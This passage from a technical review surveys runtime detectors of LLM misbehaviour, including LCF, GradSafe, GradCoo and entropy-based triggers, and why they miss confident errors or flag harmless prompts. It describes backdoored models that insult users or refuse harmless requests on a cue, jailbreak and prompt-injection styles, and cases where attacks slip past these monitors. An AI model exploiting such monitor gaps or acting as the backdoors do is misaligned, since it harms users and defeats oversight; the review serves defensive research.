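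Think@n starts several answers to the same question and stops those with a low "deep-thinking ratio", which it estimates from the opening of each answer. The ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that count as "deep-thinking". For each token, Think@n finds the first layer whose prediction comes within a divergence of 0.5 of the last layer's. The token counts as deep-thinking if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). Think@n matched or beat ordinary majority voting with about half the compute.

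This trigger fires when layers agree. Chen and colleagues found that answers were more often correct when more of their tokens settled only in the late layers, which fits the idea that upper layers add useful knowledge. A trigger that fired on late disagreement would tend to interrupt answers that are more likely to be correct.

However, the ratio does not reliably track accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. Over 32 combinations of model and test, the average correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for low next-token entropy. But correlations based on five points are noisy. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.86 on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition and −0.66 on the 2024 edition.

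Disagreement between layers late in the network is also too common to be a warning by itself. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) traced six models and found that in most of them, most tokens settle near the final layers. A threshold would need to be adjusted to each model's normal behaviour.

### Measuring drift in every layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor the layers' updates instead of their predictions. Their method, LCF, checks how the model processes a prompt and decides whether to let it answer. They designed it to catch three kinds of attack:

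- backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when a secret cue is in the prompt
- jailbreaks
- prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model has to process, such as an email.

The researchers assume that ordinary prompts produce regular changes from layer to layer, and that attacks cause unusual jumps. LCF learns the usual changes from 200 ordinary prompts and needs no examples of attacks.

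First, it takes the difference between the residual stream after one layer and the stream after the next, at the last token of the prompt:

*δ*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ

This is the update that the layer added. LCF then measures how far the update is from its average over the calibration prompts:

*s*ₗ = √ Σⱼ ((*δ*ₗⱼ − *μ*ₗⱼ) / *σ*ₗⱼ)²

The sum runs over the numbers in the vector, and *μ* and *σ* are each number's usual mean and standard deviation. This is a Mahalanobis distance simplified to ignore correlations between the numbers. A shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the sum if the standard deviation is 0.1, while a shift of 2 adds only 1 if the standard deviation is 2. The researchers found that attacks show up most clearly in the numbers that normally vary little.

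A typical prompt still has a large distance. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, each term averages about 1, so the distance is about 64, the square root of 4,096. LCF therefore converts each layer's distance into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's average. If the average is 64 and the standard deviation is 5, a distance of 74 has a z-score of 2.

### Combining the layers

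LCF now has one z-score per layer and must combine them into a single score, *D*. It uses a full Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the layers' scores usually vary together:

*D* = √((*z* − *z̄*)ᵀ *P* (*z* − *z̄*))

Here *z* is the list of z-scores, *z̄* is its average over the calibration prompts, and *P* is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of layers varies together. For two layers whose z-scores have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

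*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

The table gives *D* for three invented prompts.

| z-scores of the two layers | No correlation | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| 2 and −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 | 4.47 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the two layers usually rise and fall together. When both rise, as in the top row, the second layer adds little new information, so the score is lower than it would be if the layers were uncorrelated. When one rises and the other falls, they break the usual pattern, and the score is more than twice its uncorrelated value.

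Min and colleagues write that a signal spread across correlated layers produces a high score even if no single layer is very unusual. Under the formula, this is true only if the deviations break the usual pattern of correlation between layers. If 32 layers all had correlations of 0.8 with one another and every z-score were 2, *D* would be only 2.2, compared with 11.3 if the layers were independent. Reversing the sign of every z-score also leaves *D* unchanged, so a prompt whose updates are unusually close to the average can set off the trigger too.

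The covariance matrix for a 32-layer model contains 528 different values, and 200 prompts are too few to estimate them all well. Some layers will appear correlated by chance, and inverting the matrix magnifies such errors. LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with one that contains no correlations, in proportions calculated from the data. In the example, giving the uncorrelated matrix a weight of one quarter would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. The scores then depend less on the exact pattern, as the last column of the table shows.

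LCF sets its threshold by leaving out each calibration prompt in turn, estimating the covariance from the other 199, and scoring the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, so LCF should flag about 10% of ordinary prompts. In the backdoor tests it flagged 12.5 to 15.7% of them, which the researchers attribute to the small calibration set. Another possible reason is that each layer's means and standard deviations still come from all 200 prompts, including the one left out, which makes the calibration scores slightly too low.

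If *D* exceeds the threshold, the system prints a fixed message instead of an answer. It decides before the first token, using activations that the model computes anyway, so LCF slows the model by less than 0.1%. The system does not check the answer once the model has started generating it.

### What LCF detects

The backdoor tests covered four models, seven kinds of attack and two hidden behaviours (insulting the user and refusing harmless requests), with a separate backdoored model for each of the 56 combinations. The attacks nearly always worked without a defence. With LCF, their average success rate fell to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. The attackers did not try to keep the score low.

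The averages for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B each leave out one backdoored model, on which about 77% of attacks succeeded despite LCF. Including them raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%. Min and colleagues excluded them because they misbehaved even on clean prompts, whereas LCF assumes a backdoor that stays hidden until the cue appears. But someone who downloads a model does not know which kind of backdoor it has. If the bad behaviour already appears during calibration, LCF learns it as normal. The score would then not reveal the problem, though reading the model's answers to the calibration prompts might.

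Combining all the layers can weaken detection as well as improve it. On Llama-3-8B, 30% of one attack's prompts got past LCF, but only 0.5% got past a version that monitored just the third-from-last layer. The other layers apparently diluted the strong signal in that layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same single-layer version let through 70% of another attack's prompts, while LCF let through none. Monitoring all the layers is safer because nobody knows in advance which one will reveal an attack.

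For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the researchers used the original models without backdoors. The table gives the percentage of prompts that LCF flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak with a computer-generated string of gibberish | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
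| Jailbreak presented as a creative exercise | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Text instruction injected into an email or a coding question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious code injected into an email | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious code injected into a coding question | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

The low figures suggest that LCF partly detects material that looks out of place. Code is unusual in an email but ordinary in a coding question, where LCF caught only 43% of malicious code on Llama-3-8B. In one example, adding a dangerous command to a coding question lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57. Similarly, the smaller models' scores depended more on the wording of jailbreaks than on the harmful requests inside them.

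The activations contained information about harm. A supervised detector separated plain harmful requests from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.98 or more on all four models. LCF's AUROC was 0.65 on Llama-3-8B and 0.94 on Qwen2.5-14B.

What counts as ordinary also depends on the task. General instructions did not work as calibration data for emails or coding questions, so the researchers calibrated separately on 80 clean examples of each. An assistant that handles several kinds of work might need a separate calibration set for each.

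### Why LCF detects a shift but not a spread

LCF's predictions of wrong answers on TruthfulQA were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.57 on Llama-3-8B, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B. One reason is that a wrong answer to an ordinary question often reflects missing knowledge, so the question may not look unusual when the model processes it.

The other reason is geometric. Prompts containing an attack tend to shift the centre of the z-scores, which Min and colleagues call *displacement*. On Llama-3-8B, questions that the model got wrong had z-scores with much the same centre as those it got right, but a wider spread, which they call *dispersion*. In the 8 of 32 layers where the difference was clear, the variance was 1.73 times as large for the questions it got wrong.

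A simplified case with one layer shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the z-scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger fires when a score is more than 1.64 from zero in either direction. It then fires on 10% of harmless prompts. If the scores of bad prompts have the same spread but are centred at 3, the trigger catches 91% of them. If the scores are still centred at 0 but have 1.73 times the variance, it catches only 21%, because most of their scores still overlap with those of harmless prompts. The AUROC in that case is 0.59, close to LCF's AUROC on Llama-3-8B.

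The researchers suggest that a future version could measure how unevenly a prompt's deviations are spread across layers. This might not work on every model, since Gemma-2-9B showed no overall difference in spread between right and wrong answers.

### Comparing gradients with GradSafe

A *gradient* describes how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect the *loss*, a measure of how poorly the network predicts a given text. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to detect harmful prompts without changing the weights.

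GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. This gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to comply. The researchers found that, in a model trained to refuse harmful requests, harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain weights, while harmless prompts produce gradients that differ from those.

GradSafe measures the similarity between gradients by their cosine, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It starts with two harmful and two harmless reference prompts. It cuts the model's gradients into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B, and averages the harmful prompts' gradients in each slice to form a reference. It then compares the gradients of all four prompts with the reference and keeps the slices where the harmful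 prompts' average cosine exceeds the harmless prompts' by more than 1, which is about 8% of them. GradSafe scores a new prompt by its average cosine with the reference over those slices, and flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, a slice can have a gap above 1 only if the harmless prompts' average cosine with the reference is negative. However, the harmful prompts' cosines are inflated because the reference is their own average. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so with only two harmful prompts, some slices will pass by chance. When the researchers drew the harmful prompts at random from a pool of ten, results were better and more consistent with five prompts than with two.

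Xie and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the detection rate. On XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, guessing would score about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936, and Llama Guard, a model trained on about 10,000 labelled examples, scored 0.889. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard scored 0.635.

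These results depend on the model's safety training. GradSafe's XSTest score fell from 0.936 to 0.574 when it used the version of Llama-2 without this training. GradSafe seems to detect requests that the model has learned to refuse, so there is little reason to expect it to detect kinds of harm that the training missed.

### Removing the sign with GradCoo

In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that the cosine has a *directional bias*. When two prompts strongly affect the same weights but in opposite directions, the cosine counts them as dissimilar, so their method, GradCoo, removes the signs.

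For each component of the network, such as an attention head, GradCoo divides the gradient by its standard deviation and takes absolute values. It then multiplies the new prompt's gradient by the harmful reference, weight by weight, and adds up the products to get *s*ᵤ. The same calculation with the harmless reference gives *s*ₛ. The component's score is

*s* = *s*ᵤ / (*s*ᵤ + *s*ₛ)

and GradCoo flags the prompt if the average over all components is above a threshold.

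Suppose a component has three weights. Its harmful reference gradient is (3, −1, 0), its harmless reference gradient is (0, 1, −3), and a new prompt's gradient is (−3, 1, 0). The new gradient's cosine with the harmful reference is −1, the lowest possible. All three gradients have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it does not affect the comparison. After removing the signs, *s*ᵤ is proportional to 3×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 10, and *s*ₛ to 3×0 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 1. The component's score is 10/11, or 0.91, which counts strongly towards flagging the prompt.

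GradCoo raised the AUPRC from GradSafe's 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest and from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat. Keeping the signs in an otherwise unchanged GradCoo lowered its XSTest score to 0.575, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that directional bias is a serious problem. But GradSafe also keeps the signs and scores 0.936, so the drop may instead come from GradCoo's formula, which assumes that *s*ᵤ and *s*ₛ are positive. With signs, they can be negative, and values of −2 and 1 would give a score of 2, a very strong warning, even though the prompt points away from the harmful reference. The comparison with GradSafe is a better guide to the benefit of removing the signs, and it shows a gain of 2 to 3 points.

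### The cost of gradients, and newer versions

GradSafe and GradCoo need almost no labels, but someone still has to mark their reference prompts as harmful or harmless. Four examples are easy to find for a familiar kind of harm, but choosing them requires knowing what kind of harm to look for.

Both methods run a forward pass over the prompt with "Sure" attached, then a backward pass to compute the gradient, without generating any text. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the check takes roughly three times as much as processing the prompt. It also needs more memory, because a full gradient contains one number for every weight, or about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes each. GradSafe saves storage by keeping only the selected slices of its reference.

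In a conversation, the check has to run again at every turn. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to short stretches of user messages and kept the highest score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it separated human-written jailbreaks from artificial harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. With real harmless conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and a threshold set on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. GradSafe did no better than chance against Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful answer through innocent-looking requests. GradSafe's input was limited to the user's messages, which can all look harmless even when a Crescendo attack succeeds.

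Sheta and colleagues also describe newer methods. Gradient Cuff uses the length of the gradient instead of its direction, so it needs no stored reference. Gradient-Controlled Decoding compares the prompt with both an accepting and a refusing reply. If it detects an attack, it intervenes on the first token of the answer.

The table compares these families with the entropy triggers.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | When the trigger can fire | Examples needed |
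|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | Output probabilities | Very little, unless the system reruns the token | After the last layer, at every token | Ordinary text to set the threshold |
| Attention entropy | Attention weights | A sum over the weights | Partway through the network, at every token | Harmful and harmless prompts to choose the layer in *TERM* |
| Layer disagreement | Residual stream at several layers, and the unembedding matrix | 1 to 8% more time for DoLa | After the last layer, at every token | Questions with known answers to choose DoLa's range of layers |
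| Activation drift | Residual stream after every layer | Less than 0.1% more time for LCF | After the prompt, before the first token | 200 ordinary prompts for LCF |
| Gradient direction | All the weights, and software that can run a backward pass | A forward and a backward pass for each prompt | After the prompt, before the first token | Two harmful and two harmless prompts |

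## Does an unusual internal state mean that something is wrong?

Every trigger described so far relies on the inference that an unusual internal state or an uncertain prediction is evidence that the output will be wrong or harmful. When this inference fails, the intervention can trigger on an output that would have been fine or miss one that is wrong or harmful.

Li and colleagues argue that an unusual internal state in an image classifier is not sound evidence that something is wrong, however well the designer tunes the detector's formula. The user wants to know whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Detectors based on activations instead measure whether the image's activations are far from those of the training images, and detectors based on output probabilities measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

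### Features that overlap

The activations in a classifier's last layer before the output are its *features*. Training encourages features that distinguish the classifier's own classes, but not others. Li and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it labelled 95% of test images correctly, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the two had almost the same features. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

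Larger networks have richer features, so the researchers measured how much these could help detect unfamiliar images. They took four models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave each one an "oracle": a linear classifier fitted to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance, so the oracle's score on new images estimates the best result any detector using those features could achieve. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar photographs of things outside those classes.

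The oracle's remaining error may not be strictly irreducible, as Li and colleagues call it, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more images. Scaling up reduced the error only slowly, though, and the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle error of more than 5 percentage points.

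### Directions that don't matter

Even when the features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, a detector has to find the directions in which the two kinds of image differ. Mahalanobis distance adds the deviations in all directions, and the irrelevant directions contribute only noise.

In a simplified case, all directions vary independently and a bad input shifts only one of them, by three standard deviations. A detector that measures only that direction has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 irrelevant directions lowers it to about 0.67, and adding 999 lowers it to about 0.56.

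To measure the effect in real models, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select 32 to 256 directions, then computed the distance using only those. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not carry over from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, so a designer who doesn't know what the bad cases look like cannot know which directions to keep. In one model, using the 32 directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD images made close-up textures and wildlife photographs harder to detect.

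Training on a few bad cases only partly solves the problem. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for "anything else" whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### An uncertain label is not an unfamiliar input

Detectors based on output probabilities can also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. If a photograph of a desk also shows a computer and a mouse, a classifier that has to choose one label will be uncertain even if it has seen many such photographs. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify the ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply. The models were much less certain about these than about other familiar pictures, and output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an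 AUROC of only about 0.6.

The opposite mistake, treating unfamiliar inputs as familiar, was also common. A network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the highest softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

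The same problem appeared in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set the same way, four output-based scores missed 95 to 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset written from image captions, and 83 to 88% of examples from QNLI, a dataset built from questions about Wikipedia passages.

SNLI poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so BART may well have answered most of it correctly. If so, a detector that correctly recognised the unfamiliar source would have triggered interventions that interrupted correct answers. An unusual state therefore does not necessarily mean that the output is wrong, because the state may not come from an unfamiliar input, and an unfamiliar input may not lead to an error.

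### What carries over to language models

A language model might seem to avoid part of this criticism. It learns to predict text rather than to separate a few classes, so it assigns a probability to any text, and improbable text is unusual by definition. Li and colleagues reply with Bayes' rule. The odds that an input *x* comes from the bad source are proportional to

*p*(*x* | bad) / *p*(*x* | ordinary)

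A set of ordinary inputs helps to estimate the denominator but gives no information about the numerator.

They illustrate this with ordinary values that follow a bell curve centred at 0 and bad values that follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the detector scores each value by how improbable it is under a model of the ordinary ones. The AUROC is 0.86 if that model is exactly right, but 0.92 if it wrongly places the centre of the ordinary values far to the left. A more accurate model of normal operation can therefore make a worse detector. In this example, the correct model gives high scores to values far below 0, where there are almost no bad cases, while the wrong model's scores rise from left to right.

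This argument applies to any signal calibrated only on ordinary prompts, whatever network computes it, but the argument about overlapping features probably applies less strongly to language models. A model that predicts text of every kind has to represent many more distinctions than a classifier of cats and trucks does. On Llama-3-8B, for instance, a supervised detector found information about harm in the activations, and LCF mostly missed it.

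The dogs and textures in the image experiments were unfamiliar by design, but it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the internet. Much of the behaviour that designers want to prevent, such as a false statement about a well-known person, can occur on an ordinary prompt.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

Johnston and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, tested whether anomaly detectors can catch a change in how a language model reasons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. They then fitted detectors to trusted examples (easy questions with Alice) and tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob prompts from Alice prompts on hard questions. Because the trusted examples included no Bob prompts,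 the detectors had to identify those prompts by how they differed from the Alice ones.

One obvious shortcut was to detect the name. To make this harder, the researchers replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names of each type and used different names for fitting and testing. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the additional names improved detection only on modular addition. On every other task detection was no better, and often much worse, so some of the earlier success had apparently come from the names.

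With the additional names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best of the detectors fitted only to trusted examples averaged 0.85 and 0.76. AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean over detectors for six tasks on which both models learned to treat Bob differently.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
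| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The population task is the most worrying case, because detection was good on Mistral but no better than guessing on the other model. Someone who had tested the method only on Mistral would have had no warning. The task also had an accidental flaw, in that the correct answer was always "true" for the trusted questions and never "true" for Alice's test questions. This made even the harmless test cases unusual, but it did so for both models, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

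Using several detectors would not have helped much. Tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the others, and Mahalanobis distance scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based methods. Detectors that estimated how much each attention head affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. But simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

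Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so comparing his right and wrong answers tests whether an anomaly means an error. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance separated Bob from Alice with an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where their answers agreed and 0.79 where they differed. On Llama, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. The score was no better at detecting Bob when he was wrong than when he was right. This is a success for Christiano, who wants to detect a model that reaches its usual answer for an unusual reason, but a trigger that used this score to prevent wrong answers would interrupt many correct ones.

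### Entropy trends and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects

Harmful requests offer a more realistic test. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compute next-token entropy at every position in a prompt, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The average entropy was inconsistent at identifying harmful prompts. In one comparison, its AUROC was 0.89 on Qwen3-8B but 0.62 on Gemma-7B.

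In the same comparison, a score the researchers call monotonicity did better than the average on all three models. It is the share of token-to-token steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, entropy fell more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. On Gemma-7B it rose more often, so the researchers had to set the direction separately for each model.

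The table gives the average AUROC of this score over three sets of harmful prompts. In the first column, the harmless prompts are mostly everyday requests to an assistant. In the second, they are hard negatives from JailbreakBench, which are harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Everyday harmless prompts | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
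| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. At 0.348, a random harmful prompt outscores a random hard negative in only 35% of pairs, so a trigger that ranked prompts by this score would tend to stop the harmless one first. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.652 but lower the AUROC on everyday prompts from 0.941 to 0.059, so neither direction works for both.

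The hard negatives include a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and one about how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. A strict reader might call some of the others harmful, such as a request for an email that prompts a user for login credentials. But mislabelled prompts cannot explain the AUROC of 0.35. If the hard negatives were really no different from the harmful prompts, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A value of 0.35 means that the detector usually scores the hard negatives as more harmful than the harmful prompts.

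The most likely explanation is that the score measures how a prompt is written. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it captures the structure of prompts rather than harm. They leave comparisons with simple baselines such as length, wording and topic to future work, so counting words might work just as well. They also did not check whether any of the prompts led the models to give a harmful answer.

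They call the poor result a diagnostic rather than a failure, arguing that most harmless prompts in ordinary use are routine, so the overlap with hard negatives would cause few false triggers. They describe the score as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts, not as an absolute detector of malicious content. This description is fair, and it limits how anyone should use the score. A nurse who asks about medical waste would still trigger the system, and how often that happens depends on who uses the assistant.

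### Confident errors

Missed triggers are harder to notice than false ones because no intervention occurs. With signals based on uncertainty, they happen mainly when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Researchers often study these errors with *semantic entropy*. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Grouping corrects a fault in next-token entropy, which can be high just because the model has several ways to write one answer, such as "Paris" and "paris" (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026). But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is only one group and the entropy is zero.

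Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a large share of Qwen3-4B's answers, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero. A threshold on entropy cannot separate answers with the same score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 90 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still lets the model answer anything lets through all 600, and 15% of them are wrong.

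The researchers call this limit a *risk floor*. On biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could reduce Ministral-8B's error rate to 15% unless the model refused almost every question. Adding a probe trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect lowered the floor, because the probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong. They measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and used the correct answers to set the threshold that best separated right from wrong. Still, 10 to 40% of the wrong answers fell on the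 confident side of the threshold, and many correct answers fell on the uncertain side.

These errors recurred more often than chance would predict. When Llama answered TriviaQA questions under two different introductions, 27% of all its confident errors occurred under both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of Mistral's wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while in the instruction-trained version about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the smaller 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

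*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compares errors that vary between samples with errors that stay the same. Existing methods detected the varying errors with an AUROC of up to about 0.9, but semantic entropy was at or below chance on the consistent ones. This is partly a matter of definition, because a measure of inconsistency cannot detect consistent errors. It can fall below chance because some correct answers vary and so receive higher scores than the errors. Supervised detectors, which use the model's internal states, also did much worse on consistent errors. This result is more informative because it shows that access to internal states does not automatically solve the problem.

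Allowing a model to admit ignorance removes many confident errors, but those that remain are hard to detect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two models each question in many phrasings. They classed an error as persistent if no phrasing produced a correct answer or an expression of doubt. The share of errors that were persistent was 36% when none of the instructions invited doubt, but only 4% when one of them told the model that it could say "I don't know".

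Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of that last 4%, although results varied widely between detectors. They gave their highest scores to questions on which the model would express doubt if asked, which is where a trigger is least needed. Among the uncertainty signals, those computed from internal states did best on persistent errors. This gives some support for using internal states, but only four methods did so, and not all of them were label-free.

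Reasoning may make confident errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. A high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but could predict a wrong one with reasoning on. A trigger set with reasoning off to fire on low probability would then intervene on the better answers when reasoning was on.

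### High entropy in correct reasoning

Uncertainty is also a normal part of solving a problem. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens while Qwen3-8B worked on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.67. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". The researchers call these *forking tokens*, points where the model can continue in several reasonable ways.

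They tested whether the uncertainty was useful by changing the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading option, and a high one spreads it out. Lowering the temperature only at tokens above 0.67 nats reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it moderately at the forking tokens improved accuracy. An intervention that made the model more decisive whenever it was uncertain would therefore tend to reduce accuracy.

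HEST also reduces uncertainty at such tokens, and it slightly raised accuracy, so intervening there is not always a mistake. Unlike lowering the temperature, which can only make the most likely option more likely, HEST changes the internal state and can change which option is most likely.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the model checking its own work. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy in certain sentences, such as one where the model proposes to verify its result. A trigger that stopped the answer there would prevent the model from finding any mistake it had made.

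Most high-entropy tokens are less important than those that set out a plan. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up less than 10% of that group. Many of the others reflected a choice of wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability between them without affecting the reasoning.

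Low entropy is also hard to interpret. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that digits have unusually low entropy in mathematical reasoning and attributes this to the small number of options when the context calls for a number. Low entropy at a digit may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the calculation is right. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors.

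Entropy still carries some information about mistakes. According to *HTPO* (2026), logical connectors are among the high-entropy tokens in both correct and incorrect answers, but the high-entropy tokens in incorrect answers have higher entropy overall. HEST's developers also found that their model solved far fewer of the problems on which it had many uncertain tokens. Both results concern whole answers or averages over many tokens, so they give little support to intervening at any one uncertain token.

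### Ranking inputs for a closer look

These signals are best used to decide what to check further. Phillips and colleagues found that, without any labelled errors, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above correct ones on TriviaQA with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the model. Also, not all errors are made with high confidence. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that, across nine models of up to 72 billion parameters, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of the cases where it produced a wrong one. In those cases, a second check could examine the alternative visible in the probabilities.

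The invented test of 1,000 inputs described earlier shows how useful a ranking can be. A reviewer who read the 135 inputs on which the trigger fired would find 40 of the 50 bad ones, while one who read 135 chosen at random would find about 7. Reading the 95 false triggers would take the reviewer some time, but if the same trigger steered or stopped the model automatically, it would alter or cut off 95 harmless answers.

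Johnston and colleagues similarly suggest that anomaly detection may be useful where the stakes are low, and that an anomaly could prompt a deeper investigation. They think high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and tests.

A ranking has the same weaknesses as the signal it is based on. If many users ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects, their prompts may fill the top of the list, as the hard negatives did. Errors the model makes confidently end up at the bottom, where reviewers won't see them unless they also check some inputs at random.

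## How often do the triggers fire on harmless inputs, and what does that cost?

The invented test of 1,000 inputs described earlier had one bad input in twenty. Harmful requests are probably much rarer on a public assistant, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of interventions that fall on harmless requests.

### When harmful requests are rare

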